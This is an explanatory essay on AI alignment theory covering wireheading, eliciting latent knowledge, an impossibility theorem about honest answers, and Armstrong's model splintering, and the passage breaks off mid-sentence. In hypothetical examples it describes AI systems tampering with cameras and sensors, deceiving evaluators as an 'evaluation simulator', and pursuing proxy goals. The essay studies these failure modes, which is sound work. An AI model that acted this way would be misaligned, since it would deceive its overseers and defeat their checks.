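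*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argued that even a more intelligent AI could not work out from its observations which of the two interpretations people had in mind. If people send a reward to indicate that something in the world satisfies them, the AI may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

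Cohen and Hutter explained the argument for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, using an imagined magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An AI sees the number through a camera and receives it as a reward. So far, its rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number that reached the camera. It could test which of them matters by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The AI would then receive the number on the paper, because the reward is by construction whatever the camera sees, and the hypothesis that the number on the box determines the reward would be false.

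The argument assumes that the AI considers both hypotheses plausible at the start, can run the test without risking much reward, and goes on treating new rewards as evidence about its goal. An AI with a strong initial bias towards the box might never reach the conclusion, and one that stopped learning from rewards before it could interfere with the camera wouldn't reach it either. So the argument shows that the AI needs something besides the rewards to point it towards R1, but not that every trained system will end up wireheading.

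### Asking an AI about what nobody can see

The happy videos illustrate the general difficulty that people care about the hidden causes of what they observe, but training can score only the observations. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, from an online reference work on alignment, describes a trainer who wants an apricot on a plate and rewards the AI by pressing a button. The trainer intended putting a real apricot on the plate to be the only effective way to get the reward, but a sufficiently advanced AI would have others, such as changing the connection between the button and its own input.

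One response is to ask the AI what is really happening. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem of getting a truthful answer. "Latent" means hidden from direct observation. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera's recent footage and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out plans whose footage looks good to them. But the footage looks equally good if the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. More cameras would help for a while, but a sophisticated enough plan might make the footage from all of them misleading.

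The predictor could hardly predict the footage from a tampered camera without representing the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a "reporter", a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answered honestly in hard ones.

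Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what occupies each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Both give the same answers on the easy cases, so they get the same training score. If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. But when a plan deceives the people watching, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. They could not tell which reporter would result from gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks.

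### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this concern into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the AI's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables with arrows showing which influence which. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather using a report of measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences these measurements, but no instrument records it, so it is latent for both the AI and its developers. The AI may be able to infer from the measurements whether the sun was shining, but the developers can't check its answer against the sunshine itself. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the AI's reward.

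Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers from honest ones. An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the AI's own best guess. Formally, the answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes)

where Pr_A is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman can make an honest call that happens to be false. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, this gap closes for a capable enough AI that observes enough to work out the truth. For such an AI, rewarding true answers amounts to rewarding honest ones. Developers might therefore hope to reward true answers wherever they can recognise them and get an honest AI as a result.

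The impossibility theorem is about whether the honesty would extend beyond training. It makes four assumptions:

- An evaluator rewards the AI for giving the answer that the evaluator thinks most likely.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
- The evaluator would make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between AIs that behave optimally in every training situation, so it may produce any of them.

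Under these assumptions, even perfect feedback during training cannot guarantee an honest AI. Training may instead produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answers that the evaluator would believe.

The proof compares two reward functions. Let D be the AI's answer, and let E be the answer that the evaluator considers correct. Then define

U = 1 if D is the most probable true answer, and 0 otherwise

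Ũ = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

During training the evaluator is always right, so U and Ũ reward exactly the same answers. An AI that maximises Ũ everywhere therefore behaves perfectly in training by the standard of U, and a training method that favours neither U nor Ũ may produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, this AI gives the evaluator's answer instead of the true one.

We can extend the weather example to show how this happens. Suppose that in every training report, warm and dry weather went with sunshine, and the developers judged the answers accordingly. Later, wildfire smoke blocks the sun during a warm, dry week. The AI learns about the smoke, but the developers don't. An honest AI would say the sun wasn't shining and an evaluation simulator would say it was, even though their training records would be identical.

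If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, the outcome can be worse. Friedl and colleagues proved that when the AI can learn to predict the mistakes, every AI that behaves optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. The proof requires extra conditions, including that the AI's answer changes nothing in the environment except its reward. Random slips don't have this effect because the AI can't predict them. In the video example, an occasional mistyped label would be harmless, but actors who regularly fool the viewers would give the AI a pattern to learn.

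The main theorem follows from a more general result that applies beyond question answering. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that favours neither may produce an AI that competently pursues the wrong one. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. R1 and R2 are such a pair if everyone in the training videos looks the way they feel.

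How much this should worry us depends largely on the fourth assumption. Real training methods are not indifferent, because gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others, and it might favour honest ones. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it does not give a probability that training goes wrong. The lack of a guarantee still matters, because an evaluation simulator can pass any test that the evaluator can mark correctly.

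The theorem also does not cover methods that examine an AI's internal states. Developers who could read the AI's beliefs from them could reward it for reporting those beliefs, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report by Christiano and colleagues, has pursued a related idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The aim is to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts only that the diamond will appear to stay there. The predicted footage is the same in both, so the method has to tell them apart by how the model arrives at its prediction.

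The theorem does not rule out Armstrong's proposal either. Its proof constructs both the intended goal and the unintended one, and he wants a system that also constructs both and keeps them as candidates. But the theorem means he can't rely on the original feedback to choose between them.

### Values as functions of latent variables

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so that "sunshine" refers to the same thing for both. They acknowledge that this sets aside a difficult problem. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had described that problem in *The Pointers Problem*, arguing that human values are a function of latent variables in people's own world-models.

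His reasoning starts from two observations. First, people care about more than what they perceive. They want others to be happy, not merely to look happy, and many care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Second, people don't care directly about the microscopic state of the world, because they had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. They care about things like people, trees and cars, which they infer from their senses.

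Wentworth modelled a person as an ideal agent that chooses the action with the highest expected utility,

E[u(X)]

where X stands for the variables in the person's world-model, most of which the person never observes. The expectation E comes from the person's beliefs, so behaviour depends only on estimates of X. But the person wants u(X) to be high in reality. This makes values hard to infer from behaviour even if the person is perfectly rational. For instance, someone's choices reveal nothing about how much they value the happiness of a stranger whom none of those choices can affect.

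He gave the example of an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. If a genocide is happening but none of the pictures show it, people don't notice, so the AI may learn that they want genocides kept out of the news.

Asking people to rank the AI's actions would avoid the pictures, but people can't work out all the consequences of a complicated action, and their beliefs about the world may be wrong. Some actions might not fit into their world-model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

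Sometimes the variable a person cares about corresponds to nothing in the world. Wentworth asked what an AI should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI uses that person's world-model, it will predict poorly, but in a more accurate model the happiness of ghosts may no longer be defined. He thought the main conceptual barrier to alignment was working out what the variables people care about correspond to in the world.

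Trees are a more encouraging case. The concept "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like. Wentworth expected that even an alien with a very different world-model could recognise this pattern. Happiness is probably an intermediate case between trees and ghosts. It helps predict how people talk, behave and choose, so representing something like it would help a system model people well. But the word may cover several things that usually occur together, such as pleasure and satisfaction with life, and an accurate model of people might represent these separately.

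### Armstrong's argument in four steps

Armstrong is more optimistic than these results might suggest. His case for thinking that concept extrapolation would partly solve symbol grounding has four steps:

1. A good world-model already represents people and their happiness. It needs them to predict what people do, whatever goal the AI has.
2. A search for goals that fit the training data can therefore produce R1 as a candidate. R1 ranks below R2 but far above unrelated goals.
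3. If the AI pursues a cautious mixture of the candidates, R1 receives some weight. The AI may still make a great many videos, but it also acts to make people happy.
4. None of this requires a detailed theory of human psychology. Developers point to examples of happy people, and the world-model supplies the rest.

In his AXRP interview, Armstrong said it was his "strong belief" that concept extrapolation can partly solve symbol grounding, but that he had not proved it. He wanted theoretical and experimental results, and expected them to show whether alignment is easier or harder than people think.

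The first step is plausible, at least for systems that learn from large amounts of human data. Language models can already match people's ratings of how emotional words are, so they have some information about emotion. This doesn't show that a model has a single variable that tracks whether a person is actually happy. It may have many overlapping variables, or mainly represent how people describe happiness.

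For the ranking in the second step, Armstrong compared R1 with goals about stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He argued that, with a good world-model, it is not very complicated to suppose that there are real people who are sometimes happy and sometimes sad, and that these states correspond to clusters of reactions and hormones. This hypothesis explains the labels much more easily than the moons do.

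A rough calculation shows how R1 could be both far behind R2 and far ahead of the moons. Suppose that the developers label 1,000 videos, half of them "happy", and that people's faces mislead them in 10. R2 predicts every label, so it gives the whole set a probability of 1. R1, allowing for a 1% error rate, gives the set a probability of

0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁵

A goal about Jupiter's moons predicts each label no better than chance, so its probability of getting all 1,000 right is about 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. R1 fits the labels better than this goal by a factor of more than 10²⁷⁰, but worse than R2 by a factor of about 10²⁴. Adding more videos of the same kind would widen both gaps. A search that returned only the best-fitting goal would never return R1, so Armstrong needs one that returns several candidates. If the developers used only videos in which faces matched feelings, R1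 and R2 would fit equally well, and their ranking would depend on which was simpler.

The goal involving Jupiter's moons is a weak alternative to R1, but other alternatives are much closer to it, such as making people look happy or making them say they are happy. "Make people look happy" concerns real people, not just videos, and it fits the labels better than R1 does because the developers judged by appearances. An AI with this goal could fix everyone's face in a permanent smile. Armstrong thought that once wireheading was ruled out, the next strongest candidate would be close to what people want. This is probably the weakest part of his argument, because the next strongest candidate might be a goal like making people look happy.

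A large world-model also contains an enormous number of possible goals, so R1 alone could be a tiny share of the total. But an enormous number of those goals are versions of R1 that differ in details that hardly affect anyone's happiness, and their combined weight is what matters. Whether that weight is large enough depends on how many of the extra details are harmless, which we can't find out by counting the goals.

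The mixture in the third step relies on diminishing returns, so each further gain on a goal counts for less than the one before. After the AI has made a vast number of videos, helping people becomes a better use of its effort than making more. But the calculation above suggests that the weights can't depend only on how well each candidate fits the data, or R1 would get almost no weight.

The fourth step makes the argument attractive to developers because they could define humans and human happiness by showing examples instead of constructing very complicated definitions. Armstrong thought that the worse concept extrapolation worked, the more training data developers would have to supply, although the data would never be perfect. If it worked fantastically well, which he did not expect, pointing vaguely at good outcomes might be enough.

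He also qualified his claim that the intended goal would be the next candidate after wireheading, saying it should hold "at least if we don't change the world too much". Today, people who look happy usually are, so an AI that confused looking happy with being happy might do little harm. But a powerful AI would change the world a great deal and learn about possibilities that its original concept of happiness never had to cover. Armstrong calls the resulting breakdown "model splintering".

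## What happens to a goal when the AI's model of the world changes?

Before the twentieth century, doctors could define death as the heart stopping, because the other features of death followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, and the patient could be walking the next day. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes a hypothetical police AI that still uses the old definition. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the many "deaths" they cause. Doctors moved to a definition based on brain death, and they would have to change it again if they learned to rebuild brains.

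Model splintering occurs when features or concepts that worked in one world-model break down in the model that replaces it. If an AI's goal depends on such a concept, the AI has to find a way to carry the goal over into the new model. Armstrong developed a formalism that describes what this involves and when the old goal no longer determines what the new one should be.

### Models and refinements

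Armstrong writes a world-model as

M = {F, E, Q}

where F is the set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to hold, and Q is a probability distribution. In Newtonian mechanics, F includes mass, velocity and distance. E leaves out extreme speeds and energies, where the theory fails. Q gives conditional probabilities Q(E₁ | E₂), the probability that the situation belongs to the set E₁ given that it belongs to E₂. These don't have to be predictions about the future. The ideal gas law, for instance, gives a gas's pressure from its volume, temperature and amount at the same moment.

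A feature is only a label and a set of possible values. *Model splintering formalism* (2020) points out that temperature and the frequency of a light are identical as sets, since both are positive real numbers. Most of what distinguishes one feature from another must therefore come from Q. If Q contains the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

with P the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant, then four of the features stand in this relation whatever their labels are. That goes some way towards giving them a meaning, but not all the way. The equation stays the same if P and V change places, so the law alone doesn't settle which of them is pressure.

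The ideal gas law treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equation adds features that differ from gas to gas:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here b is the volume that a mole of the gas's own molecules takes up, and a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other. Swapping P and V now changes the equation. The two laws give nearly the same results at everyday pressures, but their results diverge when the gas is compressed. For one mole in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres for any gas. With textbook values of a and b, the van der Waals equation gives about 22.1 atmospheres for carbon dioxide and 25.2 for helium.

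Armstrong calls a new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} a refinement of M if it covers everything M covered and its probabilities are at least as good, judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. He compares the models using a map q, which takes an environment in the new model to the corresponding environment in the old one. In the gas example, q removes the information about which gas is in the container, so "helium in ordinary conditions" and "nitrogen in ordinary conditions" both become "gas in ordinary conditions". The map applies only to a part of E*, written E₀*, because the new model may include situations that had no counterpart in the old one.

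Now let R be a reward function on the old model (from here on, R no longer stands for the gas constant). A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model such that

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E₀*

Under this condition, every situation that the old model covered keeps its old score. Problems arise because the condition does not limit the scores of new situations.

Sometimes it is obvious how to extend a goal to the new model. Suppose engineers reward an AI for keeping the one-litre container below 25 atmospheres. After moving to the van der Waals equation, the AI will treat carbon dioxide as safe and helium as slightly over the limit. It will act differently, but its goal hasn't changed, because pressure is a feature of both models.

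### Rubes and bleggs

A goal is harder to extend when its target was only a set of features that happened to occur together. Armstrong borrowed an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about a factory that handles two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs are furred blue eggs that do.

An AI begins with a model that has only the features "red" and "smooth", and its reward function counts the red objects. It then adds the features "cube" and "dark" (for objects that don't glow). It could go on counting red objects, but counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects would give every rube and blegg the same score as before. So would any weighted sum

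R* = αR_red + βR_smooth + γR_cube + δR_dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1

where R_red counts red objects, R_smooth counts smooth ones, and so on. A rube has all four features and scores 1, while a blegg has none of them and scores 0. The weights can even be negative. The function R_cube + ½R_smooth + ½R_dark − R_red subtracts a point for being red and still scores every rube correctly.

This last function seems to get colour backwards, but that does no harm while the factory contains only ordinary rubes and bleggs. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it can use Q to infer that the object is almost certainly a smooth, dark cube, so it still counts the object as a rube.

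Then a red cube with fur turns up, which doesn't glow.

| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Equal mix of all four | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube (red, smooth, cube, dark) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg (blue, furred, egg, glowing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red furred cube (dark) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

In general, the family gives the new object a score of 1 − β, and the training data don't determine β, so the goal "count the rubes" has splintered.

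A goal splinters only when the AI's new model includes situations in which features that used to occur together no longer do. While every object was an ordinary rube or blegg, the AI could add shape and glow to its model and all the refactorings still agreed. It could also divide colour into red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue without splintering the goal, as long as every reddish object was otherwise a normal rube.

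In Armstrong's version, the factory has a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and a single red furred cube, so the different counts are almost identical. The difference would matter little if the AI only counted objects. But an AI that could also make them might find furred cubes cheaper to produce than smooth ones, and how it classified the furred cube would then determine what it filled the factory with.

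### Why a refactoring has to be "natural"

The definition so far makes splintering far too common because of a puzzle about induction that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support two predictions about an emerald first examined afterwards: that it will be green, and that it will be grue, which would make it blue.

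Reward functions have the same problem. Suppose the new object is a perfect rube instead of a furred one. One refactoring counts all red objects, and another counts all red objects except this one. They agree on everything in training but disagree about the new object, so the goal has splintered under the definition given so far. Armstrong notes that continuing the training for a few seconds would also splinter it. The definition is useless as a warning if every change splinters every goal.

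He therefore considers only natural refactorings. A refactoring is natural if it approximately matches the old rewards on E₀* and has a simple definition in terms of the new features. A goal splinters when it has no natural refactoring, or when it has several that are not approximately equal. An extra rube now leaves the goal intact, because "all red objects except this one" needs a special exception and so isn't natural. The furred cube still splinters the goal, because "all red objects" and "all smooth objects" are both simple but classify it differently.

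Most of the difficulty now lies in deciding what "simple" and "approximately" mean, and Armstrong leaves both open. He suggests that "simple" might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the function. He would also prefer degrees of naturalness and splintering to a yes-or-no verdict. But simplicity depends on which features the AI starts with, and he notes that it matters a great deal whether a feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures". Goodman's puzzle raises the same problem, because for someone whose basic colour words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" would be the word with a strange exception in its definition. An AI that starts with unfamiliar features might find interpretations natural that no person would think of, and miss the one that people had in mind.

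The unnatural refactoring can also be the right one. A reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined that the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave these two there, even though the definition excludes rules like "all rubes except that one". The robot could describe the exception simply if it had a feature such as "exhibit". Whether an interpretation is natural therefore depends on how much of the world the AI represents.

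### Detecting that training no longer settles the goal

Even without exact definitions, splintering can be a warning that the AI has left the range of its training. For example, the AI might learn to look inside the objects and discover that every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg vanadium, but that many rubes outside training contain vanadium. The goal could now be about the metal or about the outside of the object. The AI can notice this ambiguity even though neither it nor its trainers considered metal during training, provided it can work out afterwards what the training objects contained.

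The AI should compare each new model with the original training situation, not with its previous model. Suppose that all red objects in training are cubes and the AI represents only colour. It first moves into a world where colour and shape vary independently, but "count red objects" still seems clear because the AI has no feature for shape. Later it adds shape, and the goal is still to count red objects. Neither step seems to create an ambiguity, but comparing the training data directly with the final model would show that the trainers might have meant either red objects or cubes.

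*Reward splintering for AI design* describes a case closer to human values. After dealing with an AI, people answer a survey by clicking "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction", and the AI receives 1 point for each "happy" click. It then learns that people who click "happy" nearly always smile. The reward might be for the click or for the smile, but while the two occur together, increasing one also increases the other. This no longer holds when the AI meets people who smile but leave before the survey, or bored people who click at random.

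The AI's own actions can also separate features. An AI that learns to enforce the law treats the law as fixed during training. If it later becomes powerful enough to influence legislation, it could achieve perfect enforcement by having awkward laws repealed. Learning more can also bring features back together. An AI rewarded for making people happy in some situations and enforcing the law in others has no guidance when the two conflict. It might discover that its programmers approve of both and use their approval to settle the conflict. But this solution is somewhat suspect, because approval is also the kind of signal that a wireheading AI would try to secure.

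*Reward splintering for AI design* also proposes a way to measure how far a reward has splintered. Each candidate reward function r receives a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

where d(r, R) is the distance between r and the rewards given in training, and c(r) is the complexity of r. Let m(r) be the highest expected score on r that the AI could achieve if it pursued nothing else. The amount of splintering is

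Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

The first term adds up what the AI could achieve if it pursued each candidate separately. The second is the most that a single plan could achieve on the weighted mixture. Suppose the AI serves 100 people, and "clicks" and "smiles" each have a weight of ½. If one plan gets everybody to smile and click, the measure is 50 + 50 − 100 = 0. If the plans that earn the most clicks annoy people, and the best compromise scores only 60 on the mixture, the measure is 50 + 50 − 60 = 40.

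This measure counts only the disagreements between candidates that affect what the AI should do. That is sensible, because two interpretations of "happy" can differ over many cases and still lead to the same plan. However, the result depends heavily on the choice of d and c and on the AI's estimate of its own abilities. A candidate that uses larger units will also dominate the sum. And the AI needs a list of candidates before it can calculate the measure, which is a separate problem in a real neural network.

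### Representing the fact and the sensor reading

Wireheading can be treated as another kind of splintering. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI whose task is to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. Normally, a lower reading means less carbon dioxide, but an AI that can tamper with the sensors can lower the reading without removing any carbon dioxide.

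Armstrong suggests representing each feature twice. Counting the metal, the rube factory has five features for the objects themselves and five for what the AI's detectors report, such as "this object is red" and "my detector signals red". Each pair always matches in training, so the AI may learn the goal of maximising its detector signals. But once its model includes situations in which a detector is broken or the AI has altered it, the two versions of the goal diverge. The AI can then treat this as possible wireheading and ask for more information, or follow a standing instruction to prefer the real-world version.

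This proposal reveals a hidden ambiguity but doesn't choose between the two versions of the goal. The version about sensors usually fits the training data better, as in the example of the happy videos, so the AI needs the instruction or the extra information. The proposal also assumes that the AI has a feature for the object's real colour in addition to the detector's report. The AI gets all its evidence about objects through sensors, so it must infer the real colour from many readings and a model of what produces them. In effect, that feature has to be grounded already, and Armstrong relies on a good world-model to provide it.

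### Preserving the background

Training can also leave out things that nobody thought to mention. An AI that learns to distinguish happy people from sad ones sees only humans in both groups, so its reward function may not depend on whether something is human. It could then replace everybody with cheerful humanoid robots without losing any reward.

To prevent this, Armstrong proposed rewarding the AI for keeping the world similar to the training environment. The score for similarity is

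R_M(e) = log Q(e)

where Q(e) is the probability of environment e according to the training model. Familiar situations have scores close to 0 and improbable ones have large negative scores. In a simple version, the AI maximises the original reward plus αR_M, where α sets the importance of similarity. If α is 1, a situation with a probability of one in a thousand loses about 7 points, and one with a probability of one in a billion loses about 21. A world of robots had practically no chance of occurring in training, so it would lose far more. Armstrong suggested limiting the penalty, because a probability of zero would make it infinite.

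He added that this is "almost certainly too restrictive to be of use". If the date is one of the features, every moment after the end of training is improbable, and the AI is penalised as time passes. If everyone in the training data shares some characteristic, the AI is penalised if people without it exist. An AI also can't improve the world without changing some of its features.

One remedy is to give more examples, such as training data that includes robots marked as undesirable. Another is to name features that the AI may change, such as the date. Developers could also tell a medical AI trained on healthy people that digestion and brain activity may vary separately, so that it can concentrate on preserving the brain. But exempting a feature gives the AI another way to go wrong, and choosing the exemptions requires knowing what matters. Armstrong's example is a driverless taxi that learns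 from recorded trips to the airport. In every recording, the passengers survived and the taxi was yellow. The data give the AI no reason to value survival above the taxi's color, so the developers, who know which one matters, would have to supply that knowledge.

### De Blanc's corridor

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, published nine years before Armstrong's formalism, de Blanc (2011) looked for an automatic way to translate a goal into a new model. An ontology is a model's inventory of what exists, and an ontological crisis occurs when an AI replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer defined. De Blanc imagined an AI that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. After the AI switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not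 include them.

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the AI acts, the model moves to a new state, and the AI receives a sensor reading that depends on the state. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U a utility function on the states of O₀. De Blanc looked for a translation φ that turns each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The AI can then evaluate a new state by translating it and averaging U over the resulting distribution.

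He chose the translation by requiring each model to be able to simulate the other. Besides φ he used a second translation φ⁻¹ from the old model to the new, which need not be an exact inverse. If the AI translates a new state into the old model, works out the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get the same prediction as the new model gives directly. De Blanc measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and increases as they differ. The two translations should minimise

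Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A contains the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The subscript shows which model they come from.

De Blanc tested this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, because it often stopped at a solution that was only locally best. In the best result, the two ends of the long corridor correspond to the two ends of the short one, the second and fourth positions correspond to the old second and third, and the middle position is split almost evenly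 between those two. The AI therefore assigns a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to every other position, as most people would expect.

The corridor shows that structure can sometimes carry a goal from one model to another without labels or human help. But the result is neat because the goal concerned an end of the corridor, which the AI can recognise by sight. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four positions, the same translation would give the middle of the long corridor a value of about ½. That value could mean that the middle position half-satisfies the goal or that it has an even chance of satisfying it completely, and the AI would treat both cases the same way.

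Armstrong's R(q(e*)) has the same form as de Blanc's solution, since both translate a new situation into the old model and look up its value there. But de Blanc's φ is defined for every state of the new model, so the AI always gets a value and never detects that its goal has splintered. With Armstrong's q, which is defined only where the old model applied, the AI has no value for the furred cube but can detect that one is missing. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it was too slow for large ontologies and assumed that the AI's sensors and motors stayed the same.

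De Blanc also considered avoiding the crisis by defining the AI's goal entirely in terms of its inputs, which don't change when its ontology does. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximise the number on its reward channel. Armstrong observed that AIXI would pass from classical to quantum physics without registering anything unusual, because it adjusts the probabilities of its hypotheses after every observation. De Blanc rejected this solution because designers care about the AI's effects on the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

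### Holtman's objection

The researcher Koen Holtman objected that Armstrong was treating going out of distribution and a change in the AI's model as the same event. His example was the classifier that learns from black cats and white dogs and sorts them by colour. A white cat takes it out of distribution and it makes a mistake, but its model still has the same features (the possible pictures and the labels "cat" and "dog") and the same probabilities as before.

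Holtman distinguished splintering, which a learning system causes by revising its own features, from going out of distribution, which happens to the system. He added that in many designs, including AIXI and most deep neural networks, the set of features never changes and learning only adjusts the probabilities.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since ideas for handling one situation may also help with the other. Holtman replied that engineers would prevent the two problems differently. To keep a classifier from going out of distribution, they might control what it encounters or have it detect unfamiliar inputs. To prevent dangerous revisions, they would change the learning system itself. He agreed that once the problem has occurred, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the AI off. Armstrong was more interested in remedies that the AI could apply itself, without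 being switched off.

Armstrong has the better case on the definition. *Model splintering formalism* explicitly includes refinements in which the features stay the same and only the set of environments grows, and the white cat is an example. In his AXRP interview, he put all such changes on a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a new ontology, which in extreme cases may leave it unclear what to do.

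Holtman's distinction still matters for detection. An AI that adds a feature to its model can check its goal at that moment. A classifier adds no feature when someone shows it a white cat, so it has to constantly compare new pictures with its training data, using features such as colour and shape that may not be explicit anywhere in the network. Holtman also warned that the many existing measures of uncertainty will not catch every dangerous situation, and Armstrong accepted that detection would be a matter of degree.

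Holtman advised defining the reward using only sensor readings and motor commands, which stay in the model however much the rest of it changes. A goal defined this way can't splinter in his sense. But de Blanc rejected this kind of goal, and in the carbon dioxide example it would make the sensor readings themselves the target.

### Concepts that no fact will settle

Examples from physics may make it look too easy to carry a concept over to a new model. Energy does not mean quite the same thing after relativity as it did before, but a concept in physics usually has only one serious successor. Armstrong told AXRP that other concepts have several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, has led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

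He illustrated the moral version by imagining an AI that the ancient Greeks had built and Homer had programmed to "increase people's honour". The word has since come to cover reputation, a code of conduct, chastity, nobility of soul, the right to go first, vengeance and more. Most people in an honour culture would probably have insisted that honour was a single thing. Homer's AI could not have learned by measurement which part to increase, because there was no fact about which part was really honour.

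Preserving the whole bundle of features wouldn't have solved this problem. Armstrong's second imaginary machine is a Victorian AI told to "protect women". Middle-class Victorian women couldn't vote and, once married, couldn't own property. An AI that protected women by preserving all these features of being a woman would have prevented their emancipation. He contrasts this with the declaration that "all men are created equal", which people eventually extended to votes for women. This went against what its writers had intended, but he regards it as a success and thinks it can be traced fairly directly to the declaration.

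Events can separate a person's loyalties in the same way. Armstrong's *"Generalised" models*, a set of slides for a talk, gives the example of a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose preferences were strong but underdefined. Such a person could support both Croatia and Yugoslavia. When Croatia declared independence a few years later, those preferences didn't determine which side to take.

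Franklin and colleagues claim that every concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features. This seems too strong. People once recognised gold by its colour, weight and softness, but chemists then found that all real gold consists of one element, so they could settle whether a yellow mineral was gold by testing for that element. If happiness resembled gold, an AI that understood people well enough could discover which extension of the concept was correct. If it resembles honour, better knowledge will show where its features stop occurring together, but people will still have to choose among them.

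Armstrong thinks the features we associate with happiness will separate, as those of honour did. Today happiness goes together with smiling, saying that one is happy, certain brain chemicals, health, friends, and a continuous memory and identity. Some separations are easy to handle. A person with frozen facial muscles can be happy, and a statue of a smiling person cannot. *Reward splintering for AI design* calls other cases a "judgement call", such as whether true happiness is possible for someone who no longer forms new memories, or for a simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever. The post favours counting the person as happy and giving the program's state a separate name.

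Such a decision matters little for a dictionary, but if an AI whose goal is to increase happiness excluded people with amnesia, it could sacrifice their happiness to any other aim. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to distinguish preferences that people have but haven't explained in enough detail from preferences that are not yet defined. The AI can fill in an incomplete explanation by asking more questions. But if people have no settled view about amnesia and happiness, their answers may depend on how the AI words the question.

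## Can one system's concepts be matched with another's?

Armstrong's four-step argument begins with the claim that a good world-model already represents people and their happiness. Developers can use that representation only if some feature inside the AI corresponds to what people mean by happiness and they can find it among the others. His example of an encyclopaedia written in Linear A, which becomes readable with the help of a short bilingual text, is a smaller version of the same problem.

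### Why a short key is enough

Suppose that A wrote the encyclopaedia and B reads English. A has a set of features F_A and a grounding map g_A, which connects things in the world to those features. B has F_B and g_B. The bilingual text supplies the translation

g_B ∘ g_A⁻¹ : F_A → F_B

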